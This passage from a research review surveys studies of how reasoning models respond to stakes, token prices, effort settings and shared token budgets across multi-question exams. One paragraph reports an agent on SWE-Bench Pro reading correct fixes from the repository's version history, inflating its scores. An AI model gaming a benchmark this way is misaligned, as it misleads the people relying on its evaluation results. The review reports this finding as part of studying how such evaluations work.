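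If a reasoning model has a similar direction, a prompt about high stakes could change the model's style and so lengthen its final answer, and perhaps its trace. Researchers should therefore measure the length of the trace separately from the length of the answer. They could also check whether any extra thinking contains new calculations and checks or only repeated reminders to be careful.

The evidence for this direction is limited, though. In one example, the model had to choose between a 20-minute walk and some stretching. With the direction added, it gave advice about buying a laptop. The intervention changed the subject as well as the tone, which suggests that the direction contains information about topics. That could easily happen if the high-stakes prompts covered different topics from the low-stakes ones, such as money or relationships. Cahyono and Subramanian illustrate the changes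 with examples but don't report how often they occurred, and they didn't measure the length of the model's reasoning.

Their method could still be useful on a reasoning model. Researchers could compute the direction from pairs of prompts that differ only in what the answer is worth. They could then add it while the model solves mathematics problems that don't mention any stakes. If thinking got longer, they could compare the new direction with the one Sheng and colleagues found by contrasting easy and hard questions. A close match would suggest that high stakes make a model respond as if the problem were harder.

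Any description of the stakes adds text to the prompt, which can shorten thinking. When Rodionov and colleagues put a long irrelevant passage before a problem, the part of the trace up to the first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and the part after it by 36%. A model can check its answer in that later part, so higher stakes should have much of their effect there. The length of a story about a patient whose life depends on the answer could therefore shorten the checking and cancel out a real response to the stakes.

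## Changing the cost of thinking

Making thinking more expensive should shorten it. In the exponential example, where a token costs $0.00001 and the best length is about 6,800 tokens, doubling the price lowers the best length to 5,400 tokens, and a tenfold increase lowers it to 2,200. Cost is also easier to make credible than stakes, because a model has little reason to believe an offer of $1,000, but somebody does pay for its tokens. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reported that thinking made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text.

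Experimenters can raise the cost of thinking in four ways, which test different things. Stating a price per token in the prompt leaves the model to decide which problems still deserve a long trace. Stating a limit, such as "use at most 500 tokens", mostly tests obedience, since the model can comply without weighing whether more thinking is worthwhile. Enforcing the limit also tests whether the model has an answer ready before the cut-off, since any tokens after it are worthless. Lowering the effort setting tests how the model responds to a label that its developer trained it to follow. Adding a cost term to the training reward shows whether training can produce economical thinking, but not whether the finished model would respond to a new price.

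### Agents that pay for information

No published experiment appears to have told a model a price per thinking token and then measured how much it thought. The closest tests charge agents for actions such as searching.

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool, at most eight actions, and questions that required facts from two different paragraphs. In some runs, the tool returned only irrelevant text. One version of the prompt stated the action limit and offered 1 point for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for each call. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters still tended to answer at the last moment, and their success rates differed by less than one percentage point from their rates when the prompt stated only the limit. Useless results began to influence when Qwen3-32B stopped. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, regardless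 of what its searches had found.

When the search tool had failed completely, stopping was better even if searches were free. After judging five results in a row useless, the three smaller models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time if they answered at once and at most 7% if they kept searching. They recognised useless results almost every time but rarely acted on that judgement. The experiment used only one price, so it can't show how searching changes with price. The open models also ran with thinking switched off.

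*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) varied the penalty for looking up a document before answering. The model, Qwen3-8B, could answer a factual question from memory or look up a document first, which multiplied the reward for a right answer by a stated factor between 0.1 and 0.65. It was right 22.6% of the time from memory and 57.8% with a document, so for a question with those average chances, looking up a document gives a higher expected reward only if the factor is above 0.39. With thinking switched off, the model looked up a document for 97.7% of the questions. With thinking on, it did so for 61.4%, but this rate depended only weakly on the factor. The penalty sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning without being the basis for its decision.

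The same model could do the calculation when the prompt supplied every number. In a toy game, one of three boxes held a prize, and checking a box before choosing shrank the prize by a stated factor. Given the probability for each box, the model followed the best policy in 94% of 100 games, compared with 20% when it couldn't think first. Without the probabilities, it followed the best policy in 23% of games, but no player could reliably do so without those numbers.

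A small reasoning model can therefore weigh a stated cost against a stated benefit. Deciding how long to think is harder, because nobody can tell the model how much another thousand tokens would help. For the factual questions, Ding and colleagues gave the model an estimate of its chance of answering correctly from memory. The model then looked things up more often when the stated cost was low, although its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

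Training can also teach an agent to stop paying for more information. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) gives an example in which an agent had to pick the best of 14 options and pay to inspect them. The original and trained agents both found the same leading option, worth 93.29, within a few inspections. The original agent inspected all 14 for 134 and lost 40.71. The trained agent stopped after eight, which cost 27, and ended with 66.29. One pair of runs is weak evidence, but the trained agent did write that further inspections would lower its net value unless it found something dramatically better.

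### Announced limits

*Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) showed that putting a token budget in the prompt, such as 50 tokens, could shorten a model's written reasoning. A budget larger than the model would use anyway should not change how much it thinks. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. A budget that the model doesn't reach can't show that this length is optimal, though the paper suggests that the model converges on an optimal one.

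Agents can also keep working until they reach a limit, paying little attention to whether continuing is worthwhile. When Zhang and colleagues raised the limit from 8 actions to 16, the smaller models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. When a tool was failing, these models made about twice as many calls under the higher limit and did no better.

*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tests whether shorter traces contain different reasoning or just stop sooner. It runs the same question under two conditions, cuts both traces at the same number of tokens and compares the answers available at that point, because comparing finished traces can't distinguish the two explanations. The test uses 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 500 from MMLU-Pro.

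Telling Qwen3-14B about a token limit and asking it to be concise shortened its typical trace by 12% to 17%. The size of the limit made little difference. As the limit rose from 512 tokens to 16,384, the median trace went from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925 on GPQA Diamond and stayed between 881 and 929 on MMLU-Pro. At the tightest limit, only 1.9% of the GPQA Diamond traces stayed within 512 tokens.

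The model had still encoded the announced limit by the end of the prompt, where a probe on its activations could identify the limit with over 90% accuracy on both tests. Once the reasoning began, the probe's accuracy mostly fell to chance. The model may stop encoding the limit as it writes. The same could happen to a price per token, so a test of prices might need to repeat the price during the reasoning.

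When Carlon and colleagues cut the traces at equal lengths, the announced limit changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +2.0 points, and only one of the differences was clearly above zero. Announcing the true stopping point helped no more than announcing a different one. An instruction to reason concisely and reach a usable answer early worked better. With traces cut at 512 tokens, it raised MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. More traces had finished with a correct answer by then, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher among pairs in which neither trace had finished, so the instruction probably changed the reasoning as well as when it ended. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was uncertain.

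Lowering the effort setting mostly made the gpt-oss models stop sooner. Answers from completed low- and medium-effort traces were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers from high-effort traces cut to the same length. This comparison favours the lower setting because only its trace has reached a conclusion. When the researchers cut every trace at 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from pairs in which only the lower-effort trace had finished. The differences between unfinished traces were small and mixed, and high effort could be more accurate if allowed to finish.

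A model that weighs the gain from more thinking against its cost would stop earlier when the cost rises, even if the gain stays the same. A model that had merely learned to stop early on seeing the word "low" would also stop earlier. The two should differ in which problems lose the most tokens, but an average over a whole benchmark hides this difference.

### What more effort buys

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) call reasoning effort a "credence good", an economist's term for something whose buyers can't tell how much they needed even after using it. They ran eight models at different effort settings on AIME 2026 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond, and two sets of agent tasks, Terminal-Bench (work in a computer terminal) and SWE-Bench Pro (changes to existing software).

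On tasks easy enough for a model to solve at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort. Part of that cost came from rereading a longer history, but the cost of the text the model generated rose even faster, about sixfold.

This doesn't seem to be a response to cheaper tokens. In the exponential example, the best length for an easy problem with a time scale of 500 tokens is about 2,400 tokens. A length 4.5 times as long would be best only if the price per token fell by a factor of almost 20 million, because nearly all the possible gain comes from the early tokens. Real tasks needn't follow an exponential curve, and an agent doesn't know that its first solution will pass, so some extra checking may be sensible. Still, Sun and colleagues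 seem right that the setting works more like a fixed multiplier on computation than a budget adjusted to difficulty. A multiplier would also explain why changing the setting needn't alter how closely thinking length follows human response times.

Models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but with diminishing returns. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) shows a similar pattern for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 47 game-development tasks. The model solved 7 tasks at low effort, 19 at high and 18 at maximum, using an average of 37,699, 138,232 and 189,210 reasoning tokens per task. Going from low to high effort used about 390,000 more tokens for each additional task solved. Going from high to maximum raised the share of individual checks the model passed, but not the number of tasks it fully solved.

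Individual tasks can also go from solved to unsolved when effort increases. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, it newly solved five tasks but failed eight it had solved at high effort. But each task ran only once per setting. In a follow-up with four runs, such reversals happened about as often as they would by chance, so they aren't good evidence that thinking longer did harm.

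The costs and benefits of thinking are harder to measure in agents, because agents can act instead of thinking. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Luna made an average of 21.5 model calls on tasks it solved at every setting, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much. Higher effort can also raise success rates for reasons other than better reasoning. SWE-Bench Pro's original files sometimes contained the correct fix in their version history, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 15.9% of tasks at low effort but 75.0% at extra-high. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its extra-high success rate fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

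In all these results, a person chose the setting. The researchers also let models choose their own setting from the task description, but the models' choices were not consistently better than random allocation. The models may have been unable to predict which tasks needed more effort, or may have predicted it and chosen badly. This is the most direct evidence so far against models having good judgement about effort before they start a task, though they could still adjust well once they are working.

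It worked better to start at the lowest setting and retry at the highest only if an external check failed. This simple rule matched or beat the highest setting's success rate for every model on every benchmark. The median saving was 25.3% on competition mathematics and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond. On the agent tasks, part of the improvement in success must come from having a second attempt, which runs at the fixed setting didn't get.

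The best setting also depends on whether the user's waiting time counts as a cost. On Terminal-Bench, the rule cut the bill for GPT-5.6 Terra by only 4.8% compared with extra-high effort. With waiting time valued at $33.54 an hour, the average American wage, the saving was 19.5%. A prompt that states only a token price therefore leaves out what may be the user's largest cost.

### A price built into the reward

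De Sabbata and colleagues put the cost of thinking directly into training in *Rational Metareasoning*, which they first posted in 2024. For a question *x* with correct answer *y*, their reward for a chain of reasoning *z* is:

$$R(z) = \log \pi(y \mid x, z) - \log \pi(y \mid x) - \gamma\, l(z)$$

The difference between the first two terms is the benefit, measured as the rise in the log-probability of the correct answer. The last term is the cost, where *l(z)* is the number of tokens and *γ* is a fixed weight of 0.1.

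Suppose the model gives the correct answer a 20% chance without reasoning. A 40-token chain raises this to 80%, for a benefit of 1.39 (the natural log of 80/20) and a penalty of 4, so its reward is −2.61. A 60-token chain raises it to 90%, for a benefit of 1.50 and a penalty of 6, so its reward is −4.50. Training keeps the chains that score above the average reward for the question and has the model imitate them. Here it keeps the shorter chain, although the longer one makes the correct answer more likely. In the actual training, the model wrote four chains per question over five rounds.

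Both rewards in this example are negative, so by the formula neither chain was worth writing. But the training compares each chain only with the others the model wrote, and that comparison doesn't include answering immediately unless one of the chains is close to empty. The training therefore pushes the model towards shorter useful chains, but may not find the point where thinking stops being worthwhile.

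The method used fewer tokens than STaR, which trains a model on its own successful reasoning without penalizing length. Averaged over four datasets, the new reward cut the output of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 223 tokens to 171, while accuracy rose from 47.4% to 50.1%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, output fell from 215 tokens to 146 and accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.5%.

To see whether the models had become selective about when to reason or were just reasoning less on every question, the researchers called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning and hard if it couldn't. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens.

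| Model | Training | Hard | Easy | Reduction on easy questions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | STaR | 195 | 128 | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Rational Metareasoning | 145 | 72 | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | STaR | 202 | 130 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational Metareasoning | 139 | 89 | 36% |

De Sabbata and colleagues conclude that the reward teaches models to adapt, but the percentage savings support this only for the smaller model. In absolute terms, the smaller model's savings were nearly uniform, at 50 tokens on hard questions and 56 on easy ones. The larger model saved 63 tokens on hard questions and about 40 on easy ones, which is closer to what the exponential example predicts, because a higher penalty per token removes more tokens where progress is slow. STaR already produced a large gap between easy and hard questions without a token penalty, so the gap isn't evidence that a model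 takes the penalty into account.

### Training at more than one price

During this training, the token penalty was always 0.1 and the prompt never mentioned it. A model can do as well as possible by learning how much to write for each kind of question, without representing the penalty at all. If such a model is later told that the penalty is ten times as large, it has not learned to respond by thinking less. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) trained small models to call on outside computation under three different penalties. The penalty changed which kinds of call the models learned to make, and the largest one discouraged some useful calls. Changing these habits took more training.

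Varying the price per token during training, and stating it in the prompt, would give a model a reason to take it into account, but the reason may be weak. In the exponential example, suppose tokens cost $0.00001 each on half the problems and $0.00002 on the other half. A model that chooses the best length for each price earns only 0.4% more than one that uses the best single length for both. If the higher price is ten times the lower one, the advantage is about 14%. Training would therefore need a wide range of prices to teach the model much.

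Training a model with a range of costs may not teach it to adjust to them. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to read data files whose format it had to guess. The model could run its code immediately or test its guesses first, and the training used four ratios between the costs of testing and running code. It learned to test first at every ratio. When the prompt also gave the probability of each format, the model's behaviour varied with the cost, but its average reward was only 3.5% higher than that of the model that always tested first.

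Developers now create effort settings by varying the cost of thinking in training. According to Raschka, Thinking Machines Lab trained its Inkling model with an effort value between 0 and 1 in the system prompt and penalised each token more when the value was low. The value in effect indicates the size of the penalty, so obeying it could involve a learned trade-off between cost and benefit. Other methods teach something closer to a limit. Kimi K3's training on simple checkable tasks gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for any answer over the token budget, so tokens carried no penalty within the budget, but exceeding it scored worse than a wrong answer. *BudgetThinker* (2025) penalised deviations from a target length and finished training with a mixture of budgets so that the model wouldn't forget the earlier ones.

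DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a token penalty that falls exponentially as the requested effort rises. If the penalty at effort *e* is *λ*₀e^(−*ke*), where *k* sets how fast it falls, the best length in the exponential example is:

$$n^* = T \ln\frac{D}{\lambda_0 T} + k\,T\,e$$

Each equal step up in effort should therefore add the same number of tokens on a given problem, whereas a model that had only learned to multiply its usual length would add more tokens at each step than at the one before. Researchers could check this with the existing effort setting, then replace it with an equivalent price in dollars to see whether the model still responds the same way.

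## Dividing one budget among several problems

When several problems share one token budget, every token used on one is unavailable for the others. Thinking too long about one problem therefore has a real consequence, not just one described in the prompt. A model that uses the whole budget on the first problem scores nothing on the last. Experimenters can also vary the stakes easily by showing a different number of points beside each problem.

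### A three-problem example

Suppose a model has 10,000 tokens for three problems and earns nothing for an unfinished one.

| Problem | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 3 | 8,000 | 0.38 |
| Second | 5 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
| Third | 4 | 3,000 | 1.33 |

A model that works in the order given uses 8,000 tokens on the first problem and can't finish either of the others with the remaining 2,000, so it scores 3. A model that skips the first problem and solves the other two also uses 8,000 tokens but scores 9.

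This is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a limited capacity. A simple rule is to take the problems in order of points per token. The rule works here, but it would fail if the first problem's value were raised to 10 points. The best choice would then change to solving the first problem alone, even though all three problems would be as hard as before. Someone following the rule would instead start with the third problem, have too few tokens left for the first, and finish with 9 points. *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) notes that this rule is optimal only when it is possible to take part of an item.

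A few more tokens usually raise the chance of a right answer a little. The budget then has the same effect as a fixed penalty per token across all problems, so the formula from the exponential example still gives the best length for each one.

Suppose two problems have the same time scale of 2,000 tokens and the same possible gain, but one is worth three times as many points. With 10,000 tokens to divide, a model should spend about 6,100 on the more valuable problem and 3,900 on the other. With only 2,000 tokens, it should spend them all on the more valuable problem. Point values should therefore matter most when the budget is tight, so an exam with many problems and a tight shared budget is a more sensitive test of stakes than a single problem.

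Difficulty should affect effort differently when the token budget is tight. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used a separate program to give tokens to whichever problem had the highest predicted gain. When tokens were scarce, most went to easy problems. As the budget grew, the program gave more to medium problems and finally to hard ones.

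### Exams of 5, 10 and 20 questions

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 and 20 competition mathematics questions, with 50 exams of each length. Each prompt listed the questions, their point values and one token budget for the whole exam, with an instruction to get the highest total score. The models could work in any order, skip questions and return to them later. They gave their final answers in a separate turn that didn't count towards the budget.

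The researchers scored the same questions in four ways: every question was worth 10 points, each question had a random value from 1 to 15, harder questions were worth more, or easier questions were worth more. They also presented the questions in random order, easiest first or hardest first. The seven models were two distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, three Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

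Fan and colleagues estimated the effort on each question by splitting the reasoning wherever the model named a question and counting the tokens until it next named one. The table gives rank correlations averaged across the seven models. The correlations with value come from the exams with random points, and the others come from exams with equal points and random question order.

| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
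|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Effort and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order listed, regardless of what each was worth, and many ran out of tokens before the end. On the 20-question exams, the five open models did substantial work on an average of 8.1 questions and wrote nothing for half of the 20. DeepSeek-V4 Flash averaged 4.7. The link between effort and position grows with exam length, probably because the models work in order, which leaves the last questions on a longer exam more likely to get no work.

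Fan and colleagues argue that the falling correlation with difficulty shows that models react to difficulty only after they start a question. They say a model that decided beforehand which questions deserved more computation would show a stable or stronger correlation under budget pressure. But when all questions are worth the same and tokens are scarce, the best policy is to skip the hard ones, so good planning would also weaken the correlation and could make it negative.

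Their comparison with the best available questions is stronger evidence of poor allocation. They had each model attempt every question separately with up to 40,960 tokens, then calculated the question's value by dividing its points by the tokens used. Questions the model got wrong had a value of zero. On 10-question exams with random points and the easiest questions first, the questions a model worked on overlapped 59% with an equal number of its best-value questions, the same as expected by chance. The overlap with the earliest questions was 76%. About a third of the tokens went to questions the model had failed when attempting them separately with the 40,960-token limit. One attempt per question is a noisy measure of value, which would pull the 59% overlap towards chance, but this noise can't explain the 76% overlap with the earliest questions.

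The same models did slightly better on long exams when the researchers divided the budget for them, giving each question an equal share and having the models solve it separately. Compared with the shared exam, the models scored 2.6 percentage points lower with 5 questions, 0.4 points higher with 10, and 5.0 points higher with 20. All seven models did better with the equal split on the longest exams. Solving questions separately also removes any distraction from the others, so the division of tokens may not explain the whole difference.

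The pattern was even clearer in programming, where four of the models had to predict the output of short Python functions. They worked through the questions almost perfectly in order (0.99), and the correlation between effort and points was about 0.02.

### Signs that points matter a little

The Qwen3 models responded slightly to value, which the averages don't show. On 20-question exams, the correlation between effort and points was 0.17, 0.23 and 0.20 for the three Qwen3 models, compared with −0.03 and 0.00 for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. If points had no effect, an average over 50 such exams would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the Qwen3 results are very unlikely to be chance. These exams were also the most crowded, so value should matter most on them.

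The order in which the models solved the questions gives better evidence. When the hardest questions came first, how closely the open models followed the printed order depended on the scoring. The table gives the correlation between solving order and printed position, averaged over the three exam lengths.

| Model | Hard questions worth most | All worth the same | Easy questions worth most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
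| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

The questions and their order are the same in every column, and only the points differ. All five models departed furthest from the printed order when the questions printed first were both the hardest and worth the fewest points. In that case, Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards. A model that chose its order by difficulty alone would work in the same order in all three columns. But points may affect the order only when they favour the easier questions, because random points had almost no effect.

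DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, the strongest models in the study, did not adapt in this way. When easy questions were worth the most, they still worked largely in the printed order, so they scored 16 to 19 percentage points lower when the hard questions came first than when the easy ones did. The open models mostly did no worse with the hard questions first, although some scored poorly in either order.

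Asking the models to plan led them to work on more questions but didn't tie their effort more closely to points. One version of the prompt said that questions differed in difficulty and told the model to plan its token spending wisely. On 20-question exams, the open models then worked on 54% of the questions instead of 40%, but their average correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. A hint that they could skip questions had a smaller effect on coverage, and a suggestion to recheck answers had no effect or did slight harm. The planning prompt seems to have made the models spread their tokens more evenly, which is a reasonable way to follow an instruction to budget but doesn't earn the most points.

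The wording of the basic prompt may have contributed to the failure. It ended with the instruction to "think through each question carefully", which is poor advice when the budget covers fewer than half of the questions. It also stated the budget at the start, and the probes of Carlon and colleagues suggest that a model may lose track of that number while it reasons.

### Newer models and a visible balance

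*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. Each model's budget was either 20% or 80% of what it used on such sets without a limit. The models only wrote text in one setting and worked as agents with tools in the other, where the software kept showing them how many actions they had left.

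The researchers also ran every problem alone at several budget levels, five times each, and used the results to calculate which division of the shared budget would have scored highest. For six models across both settings, both budgets and all three subjects, this division beat the model's actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. That is partly because it was chosen in hindsight, using results the models didn't have. An equal split has less of this advantage, and it still beat three of the six models with the looser budget and no tools.

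Distraction by the other problems explains little of the gap. When Wang and colleagues showed two models all six problems but asked them to solve only one, accuracy averaged 1.1 percentage points lower than when the models saw that problem alone. Under the tight budget, the models most often missed an achievable point because they had spent the budget on other problems. Under the looser one, they more often stopped after partial progress. Agents lost less relative to the best division in 27 of 36 comparisons. Seeing their remaining budget may have helped, but they also had tools. Every problem was worth one point, so the results show how well models manage a budget but not whether they adjust their effort to a problem's value.

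### Plans made in advance

In an exam, a model can change its plan as it works. *TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested planning separately by making each model commit to a plan before solving anything. The model saw about 30 problems and a token budget, then returned an ordered list of the problems it would attempt, with a number of tokens for each. The researchers tested 20 models, ten of them both with and without extended reasoning, for 30 configurations in total. The problems covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science, programming and specialist knowledge.

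No model then carried out its plan. The researchers had already recorded one attempt by each model at every problem, including whether it was right and how many tokens it took, and they scored the plans against these records. In the main test, the budget was half of what the model had used on the whole set. The measure, triage efficiency, compares the points a plan earns with those from a random order and from the best possible selection:

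$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{V_{\text{plan}} - V_{\text{random}}}{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{random}}}$$

Suppose a random order earns 6 points and the best selection earns 10. A plan that earns 8 has an efficiency of 0.5, a plan that earns 4 has −0.5, and an empty plan has −1.5.

The researchers scored each plan in two ways. In the advisory version, they ignored the planned token numbers and subtracted each problem's recorded token use from the budget until the next problem no longer fit. Mean efficiency was 0.10, barely better than a random order. In the binding version, they subtracted each problem's full allocation from the budget, but the problem earned its point only if that allocation was at least its recorded token use. Mean efficiency fell to −0.60, and the plans missed 88% of the points that the best selection would have earned.

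The binding score makes the plans look worse than they are, for three reasons. First, a plan that gives 4,900 tokens to a problem with a recorded cost of 5,000 earns nothing for that problem, although the model might have finished slightly sooner on another attempt. Second, the prompt asked only for "your estimate of output tokens required" and didn't mention that a low estimate would forfeit the point, and an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low would fail half the time. Third, the random order was always scored under the advisory rule, so −0.60 doesn't mean that the plans were worse than random choices under the same conditions.

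But strict scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the models' estimates were far too low. In a set of single plans, 80% of the chosen problems got less than their recorded cost, typically about a quarter of it. Repeated attempts at a problem varied by only about 13% in length. The plans also rarely ran out of budget under the binding rule, so the models could have given many problems more. When the researchers kept each plan's problems and order but replaced its allocations with the recorded costs plus 20%, they recovered 89% of the difference between the two scores. Dividing the budget equally among the chosen problems recovered 57%.

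The models also struggled to rank problems by how much of the budget each would need. In sets that contained only problems the model had already solved, plans put the problem that needed less of the budget first in 61.5% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The best strategy was to order the problems from least to most budget needed, since all of them were solvable and worth the same.

In a follow-up, three models solved the problems again after being told to stay within their own estimates. They stayed within them only 37%, 16% and 6% of the time. Their accuracy rose by 2 to 8 points, but enforcing the estimates would have cut most of the attempts short.

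TRIAGE can't show whether models respond to stakes, because every problem is worth one point. Al Nazi and Roy Dipta chose equal values so that a model couldn't use the points as a clue to difficulty. Random values would also have prevented this, as they did in the exams, and would have let them test whether a plan favours the more valuable problems.

### Unanswerable problems in a plan

Al Nazi and Roy Dipta also replaced some science questions with unanswerable versions. Depending on the configuration, models left between 0% and 76% of these out of their plans, and on average 51% of the planned tokens went to them. Among the ten models tested with and without extended reasoning, using it raised the average share left out from 26% to 47%. It also made all ten better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones, on a measure that accounts for answerable questions they left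 out. Kirichenko and colleagues found a less favourable result for extended reasoning with single questions, perhaps because a planner only has to decide whether to list a question and doesn't have to refrain from answering it.

The wasted tokens are harder to interpret. The budget equalled the number of tokens recorded for the whole set, so a model had room to attempt every question and could include a doubtful one in its list without losing points elsewhere. Halving the budget would show whether models drop unanswerable questions when keeping them means losing others.

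### Training a model to skip

This kind of planning is partly trainable. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on exams of three math problems with a shared limit of 1,024 tokens. One problem came from a grade-school dataset, one from a harder competition dataset and one from a very hard competition. The model had to answer the problems in order but could write "NA" to skip one.

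In training, the model first imitated examples that began each answer with a label. The label either predicted the answer's length (under 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or over 512) or marked the problem as too hard to attempt. Problems that the model kept failing had the last label. Reinforcement learning then gave one point for each correct answer whose length matched the prediction. The table shows average scores out of 3 when harder problems came first. The model never trained with the 512-token limit.

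| Training | 1,024 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Imitation with cost predictions | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Imitation and reinforcement with cost predictions | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| Imitation and reinforcement without cost predictions | 1.19 | 0.68 |

Having the model predict how much of the budget each answer would use slightly lowered its score at the limit used in training but raised it considerably at the tighter limit. The trained model predicted the right level of use 87% to 92% of the time, though it had only a few levels to choose from and could shorten an answer to match its prediction. This suggests that language models can be trained to forecast better.

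Much of the improvement came from answering the problems better, not from dividing the budget better. With 4,096 tokens, far more than it needed, the untrained model earned 21% of the points on these papers, and the trained model earned 38%. Training also made the model better at choosing among problems. This benefit is clearer at 512 tokens, where the untrained model's score fell to 5% and the trained model's only to 31%.

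The training also gave the model no reason to consider value, because every problem was worth one point. Zhao and colleagues later rescored the same answers with 3 points for the hardest problem, 2 for the middle one and 1 for the easiest, and the trained model still did well. But the model had written those answers without seeing the new points, so the result can't show whether it would give up an easy problem to attempt a more valuable one. Like training with a fixed token penalty, training with one point per problem can teach a model to do well under that scoring rule without teaching it to adapt to a different one.

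### Accepting and declining contracts

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested a simpler choice by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. A model could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for correct code or lose $1 for incorrect code. It estimated its chance of success with each decision, so its forecasts could be judged separately from its decisions, and it learned the outcome of every contract it accepted. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, the same as declining every contract.

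All the models were overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 mainly became more cautious. It learned to accept only about half of the contracts and earned more, but it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

Each model nevertheless accepted contracts fairly consistently when its stated chance of success was above some threshold and declined them when it was below. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational and that poor estimates caused the losses. This is evidence against the idea that models ignore costs and benefits.

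It is weaker evidence than it seems, because the payoffs never changed. The researchers worked out each model's utility function from its thresholds, and any threshold between 0% and 100% implies that the model prefers more money to less. A model that had learned to say yes whenever it felt fairly sure would pass. The model also stated its estimate immediately before its decision, which makes it easy for the two to agree. A better test would vary the reward *r* and the penalty *l*. Ignoring risk aversion, accepting is worthwhile when the chance of success is above:

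$$\frac{l}{r+l}$$

The threshold should be 25% when the reward is $3 and the penalty is $1, and 75% when those amounts are swapped. If a model's threshold stayed the same, its decisions would depend on its confidence but not on the payoffs. Even a threshold that moved correctly would be little evidence about thinking effort, because the researchers switched reasoning off in this experiment.

### Indifference or poor forecasting?

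Poor forecasting clearly causes some of these failures. Models underestimate how many tokens they will need and overestimate their chance of success. The benefit of thinking may be especially hard to predict. In *Token-Budgeted Escalation for Financial Document Question Answering*, it was easier to predict how many tokens a further attempt would use than how much it would improve the answer, and no method of dividing the budget can make up for a poor estimate of that improvement.

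But poor forecasts of difficulty can't explain why a model ignores points printed beside the questions. If it couldn't predict which questions were hard, it should treat them all as equally hard and start with those worth the most. In the exams with random points, the models hardly did this. Either they gave the points no weight, or they failed to turn a preference for points into a plan and keep to it. The second explanation fits the contracts better, where each decision was a single yes or no and the models acted on their estimates. It also fits the game with three boxes, in which Qwen3-8B usually followed the best policy once Ding and colleagues had supplied all the numbers. In an exam, the model has to keep comparing questions over thousands of tokens, but it was mostly trained to finish the question in front of it.

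An experiment could distinguish these explanations by printing beside each question its points, the tokens the model needed when it solved the question alone, and how often it was right. The model would first write a plan and then take the exam. If it now chose well and followed its plan, poor forecasting had been the main problem. If it wrote a good plan but still worked through the questions in order, the problem would be carrying out the plan. If the plan ignored the points even though the model had all three numbers, that would be good evidence that the model is indifferent to value.

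Fan and colleagues have already collected some of the data. They gave models the same questions in the same order but varied the point values, so they could compare how many tokens each model used on a question when it was worth 15 points and when it was worth 1.

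## Experiments that would separate cost-benefit sensitivity from learned heuristics

A shared budget tests planning as well as effort, because the model has to keep track of many questions at once. A simpler experiment would give it one problem at a time and vary both the value of a right answer and the penalty for longer thinking. Imitation of human writing is the only rival explanation that also predicts longer thinking at higher stakes, but its predictions differ from those of cost-benefit sensitivity when the penalty varies too. No published study appears to have run the full experiment, but several have tried parts of it.

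### Crossing stakes with price

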